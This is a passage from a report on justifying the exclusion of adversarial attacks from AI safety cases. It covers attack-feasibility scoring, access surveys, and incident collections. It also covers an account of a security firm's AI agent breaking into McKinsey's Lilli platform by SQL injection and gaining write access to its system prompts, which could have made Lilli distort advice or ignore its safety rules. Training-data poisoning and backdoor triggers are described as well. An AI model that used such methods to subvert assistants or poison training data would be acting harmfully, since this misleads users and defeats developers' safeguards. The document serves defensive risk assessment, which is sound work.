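Both attacks achieved the same result against the same detectors, but the difference in time gives them very different ratings on the attack potential scale. If both teams count as experts with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment, each attack scores 6 points for expertise. The third-placed contestant's attack scores another 4 for time, and its total of 10 means high feasibility. The winners' attack scores another 17 for time, and its total of 23 means low feasibility.

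The winners were slow partly because they waited to see how others did and tried to use few queries. A real phisher with a working attack would have no reason to do either. Developers who base a feasibility rating on a published attack should therefore check what its inventors were trying to minimise.

### How many systems outsiders can reach

Attacks may also be rare because few systems are exposed to them. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI, about half of them at organisations with models in production. It asked what outsiders could access, then compared the answers with what different attacks require.

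| Attack | What outsiders must be able to reach | Respondents reporting this access |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The model itself and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | The model's inputs | 34.6% |
| Poisoning | The final training data | 6.6% |

The low figures for white-box evasion and poisoning support the sceptics, and Grosse and colleagues suggest that limited exposure may help explain why researchers have found so few incidents. But a third of respondents had systems open to black-box evasion, too many for an assessor to assume that a system's input channel is closed.

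The poisoning figure is also lower than the real exposure, because it leaves out data that somebody could have altered before the company collected it. Among respondents who said outsiders couldn't reach their training data, only 47.1% used no data from public sources, and one in ten got more than three quarters of their training data from them.

Even when outsiders can submit inputs, a limit on the number of queries can stop an attack. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about the same share set no limit. Many published black-box attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, so they would fail against the first group's systems but could run in full against the second's. Respondents who knew more about security were not measurably more likely to restrict access, which suggests that many of these limits exist for reasons other than security, such as the company's business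 model.

The respondents were mostly in Europe and North America, and a quarter of them skipped at least one of the main questions about access. Grosse and colleagues didn't send the survey to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about email assistants and other systems built on language models.

### What incident collections contain

The AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They say in their conference slides that they found no evidence of a real incident involving adversarial examples. But when they read half of one company's uncertain cases for a single month, they found 100 probable attempts at evasion.

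The gap isn't surprising, because a phishing page with a blurred logo is not news, and a security company has little reason to announce that it missed one. A keyword search also misses reports that don't use researchers' terms. The database has since added the hidden text in the Brazilian petition, but the evidence of that attack was in a court file.

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems that includes case studies. The catalogue had 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), and 57 by May 2026, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry for security staff. This 73% increase in eight months doesn't show that attacks rose by the same amount. New case studies come from both real attacks and realistic red-team exercises, in which testers play the part of attackers (MITRE, 2024). MITRE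 (2026) also reports that it has made contributing easier and now updates the catalogue every month, so the total could grow even if attacks didn't.

ATLAS now labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. An assessor can use these labels to separate laboratory results from techniques with stronger evidence, but not to estimate how often attackers use each technique. To estimate that, the assessor would also need to know how many systems were running, for how long, and how many attacks went unnoticed.

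### What 10 million hours without an attack can prove

A developer's own operating records do include the hours. Suppose that cars with the emergency brake have driven T = 10 million hours and nobody has noticed an attack. Let λ be the average number of attacks per hour and d the chance that somebody notices an attack when it happens. If attacks occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of noticing none is

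e^(−λdT).

The 95% upper limit is the value of λ at which this probability falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would be less than 5% likely. Solving the equation gives

λ = ln(20) / (dT) ≈ 3 / (dT).

The limit is 3 in 10 million per hour if every attack is noticed, and 3 in a million if only one in ten is. The table also shows what these limits would mean for the earlier example of a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year.

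| Share of attacks noticed | Upper limit per hour | Upper limit for the fleet per year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 in 10 million | 120 attacks |
| One in ten | 3 in 1 million | 1,200 attacks |
| One in 100 | 3 in 100,000 | 12,000 attacks |
| None | No limit | No limit |

Even the best case falls far short of that example's safety target of at most two successful panels a year across the fleet, or one per 200 million hours. To support that target with 95% confidence, the developer would need 600 million hours without an attack, which would take the fleet a year and a half to drive. If only one attack in ten is noticed, it would take 15 years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the network several times.

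The value of d is hard to establish. When a car brakes for no obvious reason, the driver may blame the software, and a mechanic will find nothing wrong with the car. To recognise an attack, somebody would have to save the camera images and notice the panel in them. Grosse and colleagues asked their respondents to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers were so widely spread around 50 that the researchers considered them unusable.

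A larger problem is the assumption that λ stays constant. If nobody has yet worked out how to make a panel that fools the brake, the cars will complete their 10 million hours without an attack, even if somebody publishes a working design a month later. The records can put a limit on our estimate of the past rate, but that limit isn't valid for the future rate if attackers' behaviour changes.

### The break-in at McKinsey

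In February 2026, an AI agent broke into Lilli, an internal AI platform that McKinsey consultants use to analyse documents and search the firm's research. The agent belonged to CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 entry points, 22 of which required no login. One of these saved users' searches to a database. The software handled the search text safely but pasted the names of the data fields straight into the database command, which made SQL injection possible. The agent's attempts produced error messages that revealed more about the command each time, and after 15 rounds it was receiving live data.

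CodeWall says the agent had full access to the database within two hours, without human help. McKinsey (2026) confirmed the flaw and said the company had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, with an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data.

In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian finds the flaw credible but says the scale is unproven. CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages but didn't make clear whether the agent had retrieved them or only had access to them. Kiledjian also thinks the two-hour claim needs more technical evidence. CodeWall has an obvious interest in making its product look impressive.

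This case supports the argument that attackers have easier routes than fooling a model. The agent got in through an ordinary programming mistake. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2023) makes the same point by comparing machine learning with cryptography, where flaws are much easier to find in the surrounding software than in the mathematics. To steal a model, for instance, it is usually easier to hack the computer that stores it than to reconstruct it from carefully chosen queries.

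But the break-in could also have enabled an adversarial attack. Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that control how it answers, were in the same database, and the agent had write access to it. According to CodeWall, an intruder could have rewritten the prompts with a single command, telling Lilli to distort financial advice or ignore its safety rules for every consultant who used it. CodeWall says it did no more than necessary to confirm the flaws.

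CodeWall also claims that such a change would leave no trace. Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because some companies log changes to their databases or keep old versions of their prompts. He recommends that companies protect prompts as carefully as their most valuable data.

Whether outsiders could reach the input channel of Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform, depended on a database and 22 unprotected entry points that had nothing to do with the model. Before the break-in, an assessor might well have described the channel as closed because Lilli was a tool for employees. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* notes that the flaw had gone undetected for two years despite conventional scans. A carmaker could make a similar mistake about the images it collects for training, even if no stranger can reach the cameras in its cars.

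### How long an effort estimate lasts

An estimate of the effort an attack takes can become outdated even if the system doesn't change. After the phishing competition, the Kaspersky team and the third-placed contestant both published their methods, and Apruzzese and colleagues later released code and data from their analysis. Someone attacking a similar detector today could start from a working solution instead of spending 12 days finding one. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 research papers on attacks and defences from 2019 to 2021 and found that 51% had published code. Without published code, others may have to rebuild the attack, as Wang and colleagues did for the road-sign stickers.

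Attackers can also reduce the effort by practising on a substitute model, which may be their best option where trial and error is impossible. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, for example, 7.4% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but not see the outputs. However, Wang and colleagues' tests on production cars showed that attacks don't transfer reliably.

Attackers may not need gradients for this kind of practice either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. Gradients mainly help by indicating which changes to try, so the attacker has to test fewer. Without them, the attacker needs more computing time, which is easy to buy, but less expertise.

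In 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of an adversarial attack was engineering a tool that could produce varied attacks with no obvious common signature, not the optimisation behind an adversarial example (quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues). That cost gave criminals a good reason to prefer simpler methods, but the reason is probably weaker now that AI systems can do much of this kind of programming.

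CodeWall's agent is one example of AI taking over expert work, if the company's account is accurate. Another is the language model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections against its own browser agent. Both worked on software or text, where an agent can test a variant and try another within seconds. An agent that designs a roadside panel can do this in a simulator, but somebody then has to print the panel and drive past it to test it on the road.

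The attack on the pixels in a car's camera data path scored 40 points in the earlier example. The table shows how that score would change under two assumptions. The first is that AI helps a proficient attacker do six months of expert work in a month. The second is that the car also has a flaw that lets the attacker reach the camera data over the internet.

| Factor | Original score | With AI help | With AI help and remote access |
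|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 24 | 10 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Low | High |
| Risk with severe impact | 2 | 3 | 5 |

With AI help alone, the risk rises from 2 to 3, the level at which companies commonly start to reduce it. The attacker still needs physical access to the victim's car, which programming skill can't provide. Remote access removes that need and makes the attack about as feasible as the phishing contestant's.

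We can't tell from the McKinsey break-in which of these columns describes a real car. Lilli was on the internet, with public documentation and informative error messages. A car's camera link or a factory's control network may have none of these, and may use unfamiliar hardware that an agent can't practise on. Success against a web platform is better evidence about a carmaker's servers than about its cars, though it matters for the cars too if those servers can send them software or commands.

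Developers can use the same agents to find flaws before attackers do, which is the service CodeWall sells. How much this helps depends on how quickly they can fix what they find. McKinsey repaired a web service within hours, but a carmaker may have to test an update to its braking software and then install it in a million cars.

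## How to justify leaving attacks out of a safety case

To justify leaving an attack out of a safety case, a developer has to replace vague claims with specific ones that are easier to check. "An attacker would need extreme effort" is hard to check because it leaves out who the attacker is, which route they would take and what would stop them. "Only two engineers can load a new model, and they have to do it at the machine with a key from a locked cabinet" is much easier to check, because an assessor can go and look.

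### What the record should contain

A justified exclusion records:

1. every input channel, including settings, updates and training data;
2. everyone who can write to each channel;
3. the barrier that keeps other people out;
4. dated evidence that the barrier works;
5. the worst consequence if the barrier fails;
6. a named owner of the decision;
7. the events that reopen it.

Developers easily forget channels that don't carry ordinary inputs, such as the database that held the prompts for McKinsey's platform. Aviation developers may already have a starting point. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes objectives from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) under which an applicant should break the system's functions down to the lowest level and list its intended users. The breakdown helps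 developers find channels, but the list of intended users isn't enough to justify excluding attacks, because a supplier's technician or someone with a stolen password may also be able to write to a channel.

Evidence that a barrier works should come from trying to get past it, because a written policy shows only that someone intended the barrier to exist. Tests can also miss weaknesses, as the scans at McKinsey did, so showing that no cable leaves a cabinet is better evidence than a scan that found nothing.

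The owner should be a person with the authority to refuse a change. If the record names only a department, the safety and security teams can each assume the other is watching.

### An exclusion that holds

Suppose a factory casts 5,000 metal housings a day for household water pumps, and 1% of them are cracked. A camera photographs each housing on the conveyor, a neural network checks the photo for cracks, and a gate pushes the housings it flags into a bin. The network catches 48 of the 50 cracked housings on an average day. Every finished pump then goes through a pressure test, which catches 99% of the cracked housings that reach it.

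The camera, its computer and the gate share a small data network with no connection to the office or the internet. The factory lists five input channels:

| Channel | Who can write to it | Barrier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera's view | Line staff | Locked hall with badge entry | A visitor without a badge tried to get in and failed |
| The image cable | Two maintenance engineers | Locked cabinet | Inspection of the cabinet and its key log |
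| Settings | Shift supervisors | Password entered at the machine | A tester without the password couldn't change them |
| Model updates | Two maintenance engineers | The computer accepts only files that the factory has signed | An engineer tried an unsigned file and the computer refused it |
| Training images | The factory's inspectors | Images come only from this camera, and two inspectors label each one | Comparison of a sample with the camera's log |

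An engineer checks the isolation by tracing every cable that leaves the cabinet, looking for wireless adapters, and trying to reach the camera from an office computer. The USB drive that carries updates deserves the most attention, because it regularly moves between this network and others. The signature check stops a false model, but not malicious software that attacks the computer when the drive is opened. The engineers scan the drive on a separate machine first, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

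Suppose every barrier fails and an attacker makes the network pass every housing. The pressure test then receives 50 cracked housings a day, up from two. It misses 1% of them, so one bad pump reaches a customer every two days rather than every 50. A leaking pump can flood a cellar but is unlikely to injure anyone. If the attacker instead makes the network reject every housing, the factory loses production.

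A simple alarm can shorten a crude attack. A separate counter on the gate stops the line after 1,000 housings without a rejection. If the network normally rejects 1% of housings at random, a run that long happens by chance about once every

1 / (0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 2.3 million housings,

or once in 460 working days. An attack that passes everything would let about ten cracked housings through to the pressure test before the line stopped. A careful attacker would leave enough rejections to avoid the alarm, so one bad pump every two days remains the worst case.

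Staff on the line could also attack the network, but a worker who wants to ship cracked housings can lift them past the gate, which is easier and does at least as much damage.

The factory's record might read:

> The factory excludes deliberate attacks on the crack-detection network from detailed analysis. Only the staff on the attached list can write to its five input channels, and engineers tested every barrier in September 2026. If all the barriers fail, one leaking pump may reach a customer every two days. Ruth Hale, controls engineer, is responsible for this decision and must approve any change to the data network, the model, its training images or the pressure test. The decision expires after 12 months.

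This exclusion is sound. An outsider would have to enter a locked hall or get malicious software past the checks on the USB drive, and the attack would achieve only some leaking pumps. If an assessor borrowed the example matrix from the automotive security standard, very low feasibility and moderate impact would give the lowest risk level.

### Three changes to the factory

If the factory accepts the camera supplier's offer of cheaper maintenance over a remote connection, the claim that only the factory's staff can write to the settings becomes false. The supplier's technicians could then write to them too, and so could anyone who steals their password. The signature still protects the model if only the factory holds the signing key, but an intruder could set the score needed to report a crack so high that the network never reports one.

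An attacker's likely effort changes as well. If the supplier uses the same connection for 200 factories, an attacker who would never bother with one pump maker might think the whole customer list worth months of work. The factory can justify the exclusion again by keeping the remote cable unplugged except during agreed sessions, and having an engineer connect it for each session and check the settings afterwards.

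The original factory might later retrain the network on photographs of failed pumps that customers send in through a warranty website. The camera would be as isolated as before, but outsiders could now add to the training data. An attacker could upload pictures of cracked housings and blame the leaks on loose seals, so that the factory labels the housings as sound.

A backdoor triggered by a painted mark would still require somebody to paint the mark on housings on the line. But an attacker who trains the network to ignore a common type of hairline crack needs no further access, because such cracks already occur in normal production.

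The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends digital signatures and records of where data came from. A signature can't show that a customer's photograph was genuine to begin with, so the factory needs another check. It could use customers' photographs only for testing, or have an inspector examine the returned pump before labelling its photograph.

In the third case, the company puts the same network into a public phone app so that plumbers can check installed pumps for cracks. Attackers can now extract the network from the app and study it, but they still can't reach the factory's camera. The factory's justification for excluding attacks remains valid because it didn't depend on the network being secret. If it had, the app would have invalidated it.

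The exclusion doesn't cover the app. Anyone can submit a photograph, and no pressure test follows the app's answer. Someone selling a used pump could fill and paint over a crack until the app approves the pump. The company has to assess the app as a new system, even though it uses the same model.

### When to reopen the decision

The people who make such changes may not realise that the changes affect safety. A maintenance manager arranges the remote connection, a data team adds the photographs, and a sales team launches the app. "A material change in the threat environment" will probably mean nothing to them, so the record should describe reopening events in terms they will recognise, such as "any new remote login" or "any new source of training images".

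Events outside the factory, such as a break-in at the supplier or a published attack on a similar inspection system, should reopen the decision to leave attacks out of the safety case. So should a failed barrier test or an unexplained alarm.

A change in the consequences is easier to miss. Suppose a manager drops the pressure test to save money because so few cracked housings reach it. An attack would take the same effort as before, but it could now send 50 cracked pumps a day to customers instead of one every two days.

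The expiry date covers changes too gradual to be marked by a single event, such as AI tools making expert work cheaper. The twelve-month period is a judgement, and a shorter one makes sense where attackers can test and improve their methods quickly.

### The cost of listing every channel

A company may reasonably object that this is too much work for low-risk systems. If it runs 40 models and a full record takes two days per model, the records will take 80 days, mostly for systems that sort documents or forecast sales and can't seriously hurt anyone. Staff may also start copying barriers from earlier records without testing them.

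The company can avoid most of this work by considering the consequences first. For each model, someone assumes the worst possible output and traces what would happen to the people and software that use it. At an hour per model, all 40 would take five eight-hour days. If six models could cause serious harm, their full records would take another 12 days, for a total of 17 days instead of 80. The other 34 need only a few lines stating why any output is tolerable, who owns the decision, and that any new use of the output reopens the decision.

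EASA (2026) suggests a similar filter for AI-based tools in aviation organisations. A tool needs qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its task, if people rely on its outputs for safety without full and independent verification. If someone does verify the outputs this way, the tool may not need qualification.

The quick check can go wrong when nobody knows where an output is used. For example, someone might connect a seemingly harmless sales forecast to the software that orders medicines for a hospital. The objection is therefore a good reason to shorten the record, but not to skip the question about consequences.

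### Between exclusion and full analysis

When one premise is weak, a developer can often do something less expensive than a full analysis.

One option is to test a limited number of attacks, but an attacker may still succeed even if all of those tests fail. Suppose the developer of the emergency brake tries 60 panel designs and none works. The developer can then be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of such designs work. But if 5% do, an attacker who tries ten has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that works.

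Let q be the share of designs that work. The chance that a tester's n designs all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the chance that an attacker's m designs all fail is (1 − q)ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, the developer needs

n / m = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.

The developer therefore needs about 58 failed designs for each design the attacker will try, or 580 for an attacker who tries ten. A simulator can run that many, and the developer can print a sample to check that the simulator is realistic. The calculation assumes the attacker picks designs at random from the same kinds as the tester, so it understates the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure.

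Barriers outside the model, such as the pressure test or a payment limit, also catch ordinary mistakes. They need to rely on different information than the model does. A second network that examines the same photograph for cracks may make the same mistake, but the result of a water pressure test doesn't depend on the photograph.

Monitoring works when harm builds up slowly enough for somebody to intervene. In their joint assessment of driving networks, Pavlitska and colleagues rate nine threats and accept only one, a delay in passing the network's outputs to the planning software. They rate its feasibility and risk as low, but still combine acceptance with monitoring.

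A developer can also restrict where the system runs. A delivery robot that would be easy to fool in the street may be acceptable inside a fenced depot, where the owner controls who can put up a sign. The software should enforce the restriction, for example by stopping the robot at the fence. If the restriction appears only in the manual, the justification for leaving out attacks depends on every user reading and obeying it.

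These options are not enough, and the developer still needs a robust model, when outsiders can deliver crafted inputs, a wrong output can cause serious harm before anyone can intervene, and an outside barrier would disable the function. For example, a braking system that must stop for pedestrians the radar misses can't require radar confirmation.

The robust training should then cover stickers and printed figures at various angles, and the safety case still needs evidence about the attacks that succeed despite this training.

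### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples.

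The article doesn't expressly permit a developer to exclude attacks as unlikely. But the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so low likelihood can help to justify lighter measures, though the argument is incomplete if it leaves out severity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, examine the difficulties of putting these provisions into practice and hope their analysis will inform the standards that fill in the details.

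The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. A 2026 amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The factory must first work out whether its camera counts as high-risk. The European Commission has published draft guidance with examples and took comments on it until 23 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026).

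CEN/CLC/JTC 21, a European standards committee, is writing a standard to support Article 15. Its May 2026 draft, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), would have developers identify vulnerabilities and threats, determine which risks are relevant, and document the results. It also has a clause on risk acceptance. This order suggests that a developer can accept a risk only after examining it, even if it seems unlikely.

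The draft defines likelihood as the chance of something happening, whether determined "objectively or subjectively, qualitatively or quantitatively". A reasoned judgement about the effort an attack would take could therefore count, even without a measured attack rate. Where a protective technique isn't reasonably attainable, a developer may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation, but this permission doesn't depend on how likely attacks are.

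The committee may still change the text, which is planned for publication in January 2027. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

Until then, developers have to rely partly on general security standards. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, points them to ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. Following it can support a claim that outsiders can't reach the factory's computer, but not a claim that a driving network resists printed panels.

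### Aviation and road vehicles

The AI Act applies to aircraft through aviation law and to cars through vehicle law, so Article 15 doesn't directly bind the developer of the emergency brake. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal whose summary page describes detailed specifications that respond to the part of the Act containing Article 15.

The specifications aren't final. Public comments closed in March, and in September EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its latest guidance paper, which extends to advanced automation whose human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed in August.

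In its September 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA calls for assurance effort in proportion to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. A short analysis could therefore be enough for a well-protected, low-risk system. But EASA also suggests that authorities ask how applicants will detect and manage cyber threats after deployment, and applicants can't answer that by saying attacks are unlikely. The paper contains no rule that permits excluding attacks only because they are unlikely.

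Aviation organisations also have conventional security duties under EU information-security rules, which began to apply in October 2025 and February 2026, according to EASA. An applicant may be able to use the resulting controls as evidence for a barrier if those controls cover the channels that lead to the model.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, and UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles. Pavlitska and colleagues consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, and report that it recommends redundancy and robustness testing. They don't mention any provision for excluding attacks as unlikely, so a developer who cites the standard for that purpose should be able to identify the clause.

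UL 4600 goes further on attacks. Pavlitska and colleagues report that it explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. If so, the developer of an autonomous car can't leave attacks out of the safety case without explaining why. Testing the barriers to an attack and stating its worst consequence might be enough to justify the exclusion, but just saying that an attack would take extreme effort would not.
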